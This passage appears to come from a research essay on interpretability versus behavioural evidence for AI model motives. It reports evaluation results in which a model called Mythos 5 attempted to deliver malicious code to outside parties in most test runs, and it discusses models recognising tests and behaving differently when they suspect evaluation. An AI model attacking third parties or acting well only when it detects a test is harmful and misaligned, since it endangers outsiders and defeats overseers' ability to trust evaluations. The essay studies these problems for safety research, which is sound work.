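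Researchers could narrow down the explanations by examining the model's activations. They could use the question-and-answer runs to find a pattern of activations that distinguishes "real person" from "simulated person", and then look for it during the attack. If the pattern for "real person" is present and the attack continues, the model has the information but doesn't act on it. If the pattern is absent, they could add it and see whether the model stops. They would still need to check that the pattern means the same thing in both settings and that the model doesn't stop just because adding the pattern disrupts it.

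### Why newer models attacked less

Equally good behaviour can also have different causes. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the original incident. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, but the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Newer models may be better at respecting the limits of a task, or better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

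According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the models' caution, while AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations predict good behaviour in tests that the model recognises, but they differ on ordinary use and on tests it doesn't recognise. Behaviour could therefore separate them in principle, but realistic tests are hard to build. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

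Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but in its reasoning Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. A simple behavioural test of these stated reasons would be to remove the obstacles. If the reasons are accurate, only GPT-5.5's behaviour should change.

Anthropic collects internal evidence about whether its models recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that internal signs of test awareness are connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of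 this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. To measure that effect, researchers would have to suppress the awareness inside the network and see whether the model behaves worse.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Whether behaviour is enough depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent would have gone Short if the worker had been absent | Run the agent with the worker absent |
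| It responds to the worker, not the light | Change the worker and the light separately |
| Its network contains information about the worker | A probe, compared with one on an untrained network |
| This activation affected the choice | Change the activation within its normal range, with controls for backup components |
| It went Long because it predicted a collision | Show that an activation follows the chance of a collision as the environment varies, and that changing it alters the route as the prediction would |

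Behavioural experiments fully support the first two claims, and the person asking doesn't need internal evidence for them. A claim about prediction requires both changing the environment, to show what the activation represents, and changing the activation, to show whether the agent uses it. For a claim about motive, the researcher also has to show what the agent was trying to achieve across many situations, including some where the suspected goal and the alternatives lead to different actions.

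### Scoring both on agents with a known mechanism

Researchers can't settle how reliable these methods are by applying them only to agents whose reasons nobody knows. A better test would use agents built with a known mechanism:

1. Build pairs of networks that choose the same actions by different means, such as simulating outcomes and looking them up. To be certain of the mechanism, set the weights by hand. Training a network on the entries of a table doesn't guarantee that it will store them as a table.
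2. Include some networks with idle pathways or backup components.
3. Give one team control of the inputs only, another control of the activations for a fixed set of inputs, and a third control of both. Don't tell any team how the networks work.
4. Ask each team to identify every network's mechanism and to predict what the network will do after damage, after further training and in new states.

For pairs that agree on every input, the team with only the inputs can do no better than chance at identifying the mechanism. The test should therefore also include pairs that disagree in a few rare states, to measure how often that team finds those states. For the team with only activations, the test should mainly measure how often it reports a mechanism that isn't there.

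Parts of this test already exist. Déletang and colleagues knew how agents A and B had trained, and could tell them apart with their behavioural method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) covers the internal side. The researchers train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't ensure that the description is true, so they checked their case studies with independent methods. They also tested the descriptions on a model with a deliberately created fault. AI agents that used the descriptions to investigate the model outperformed the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the data that had produced the fault.

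That benchmark measures whether an investigator can find what is wrong with a model, which is easier than showing what caused a particular action. Deliberately created faults may also be more distinct than those from ordinary training. Similarly, networks with hand-set weights probably have tidier parts than a trained agent. A method that scores well on them might still fail on a model like Mythos 5, but a low score would be a good reason to distrust it there.
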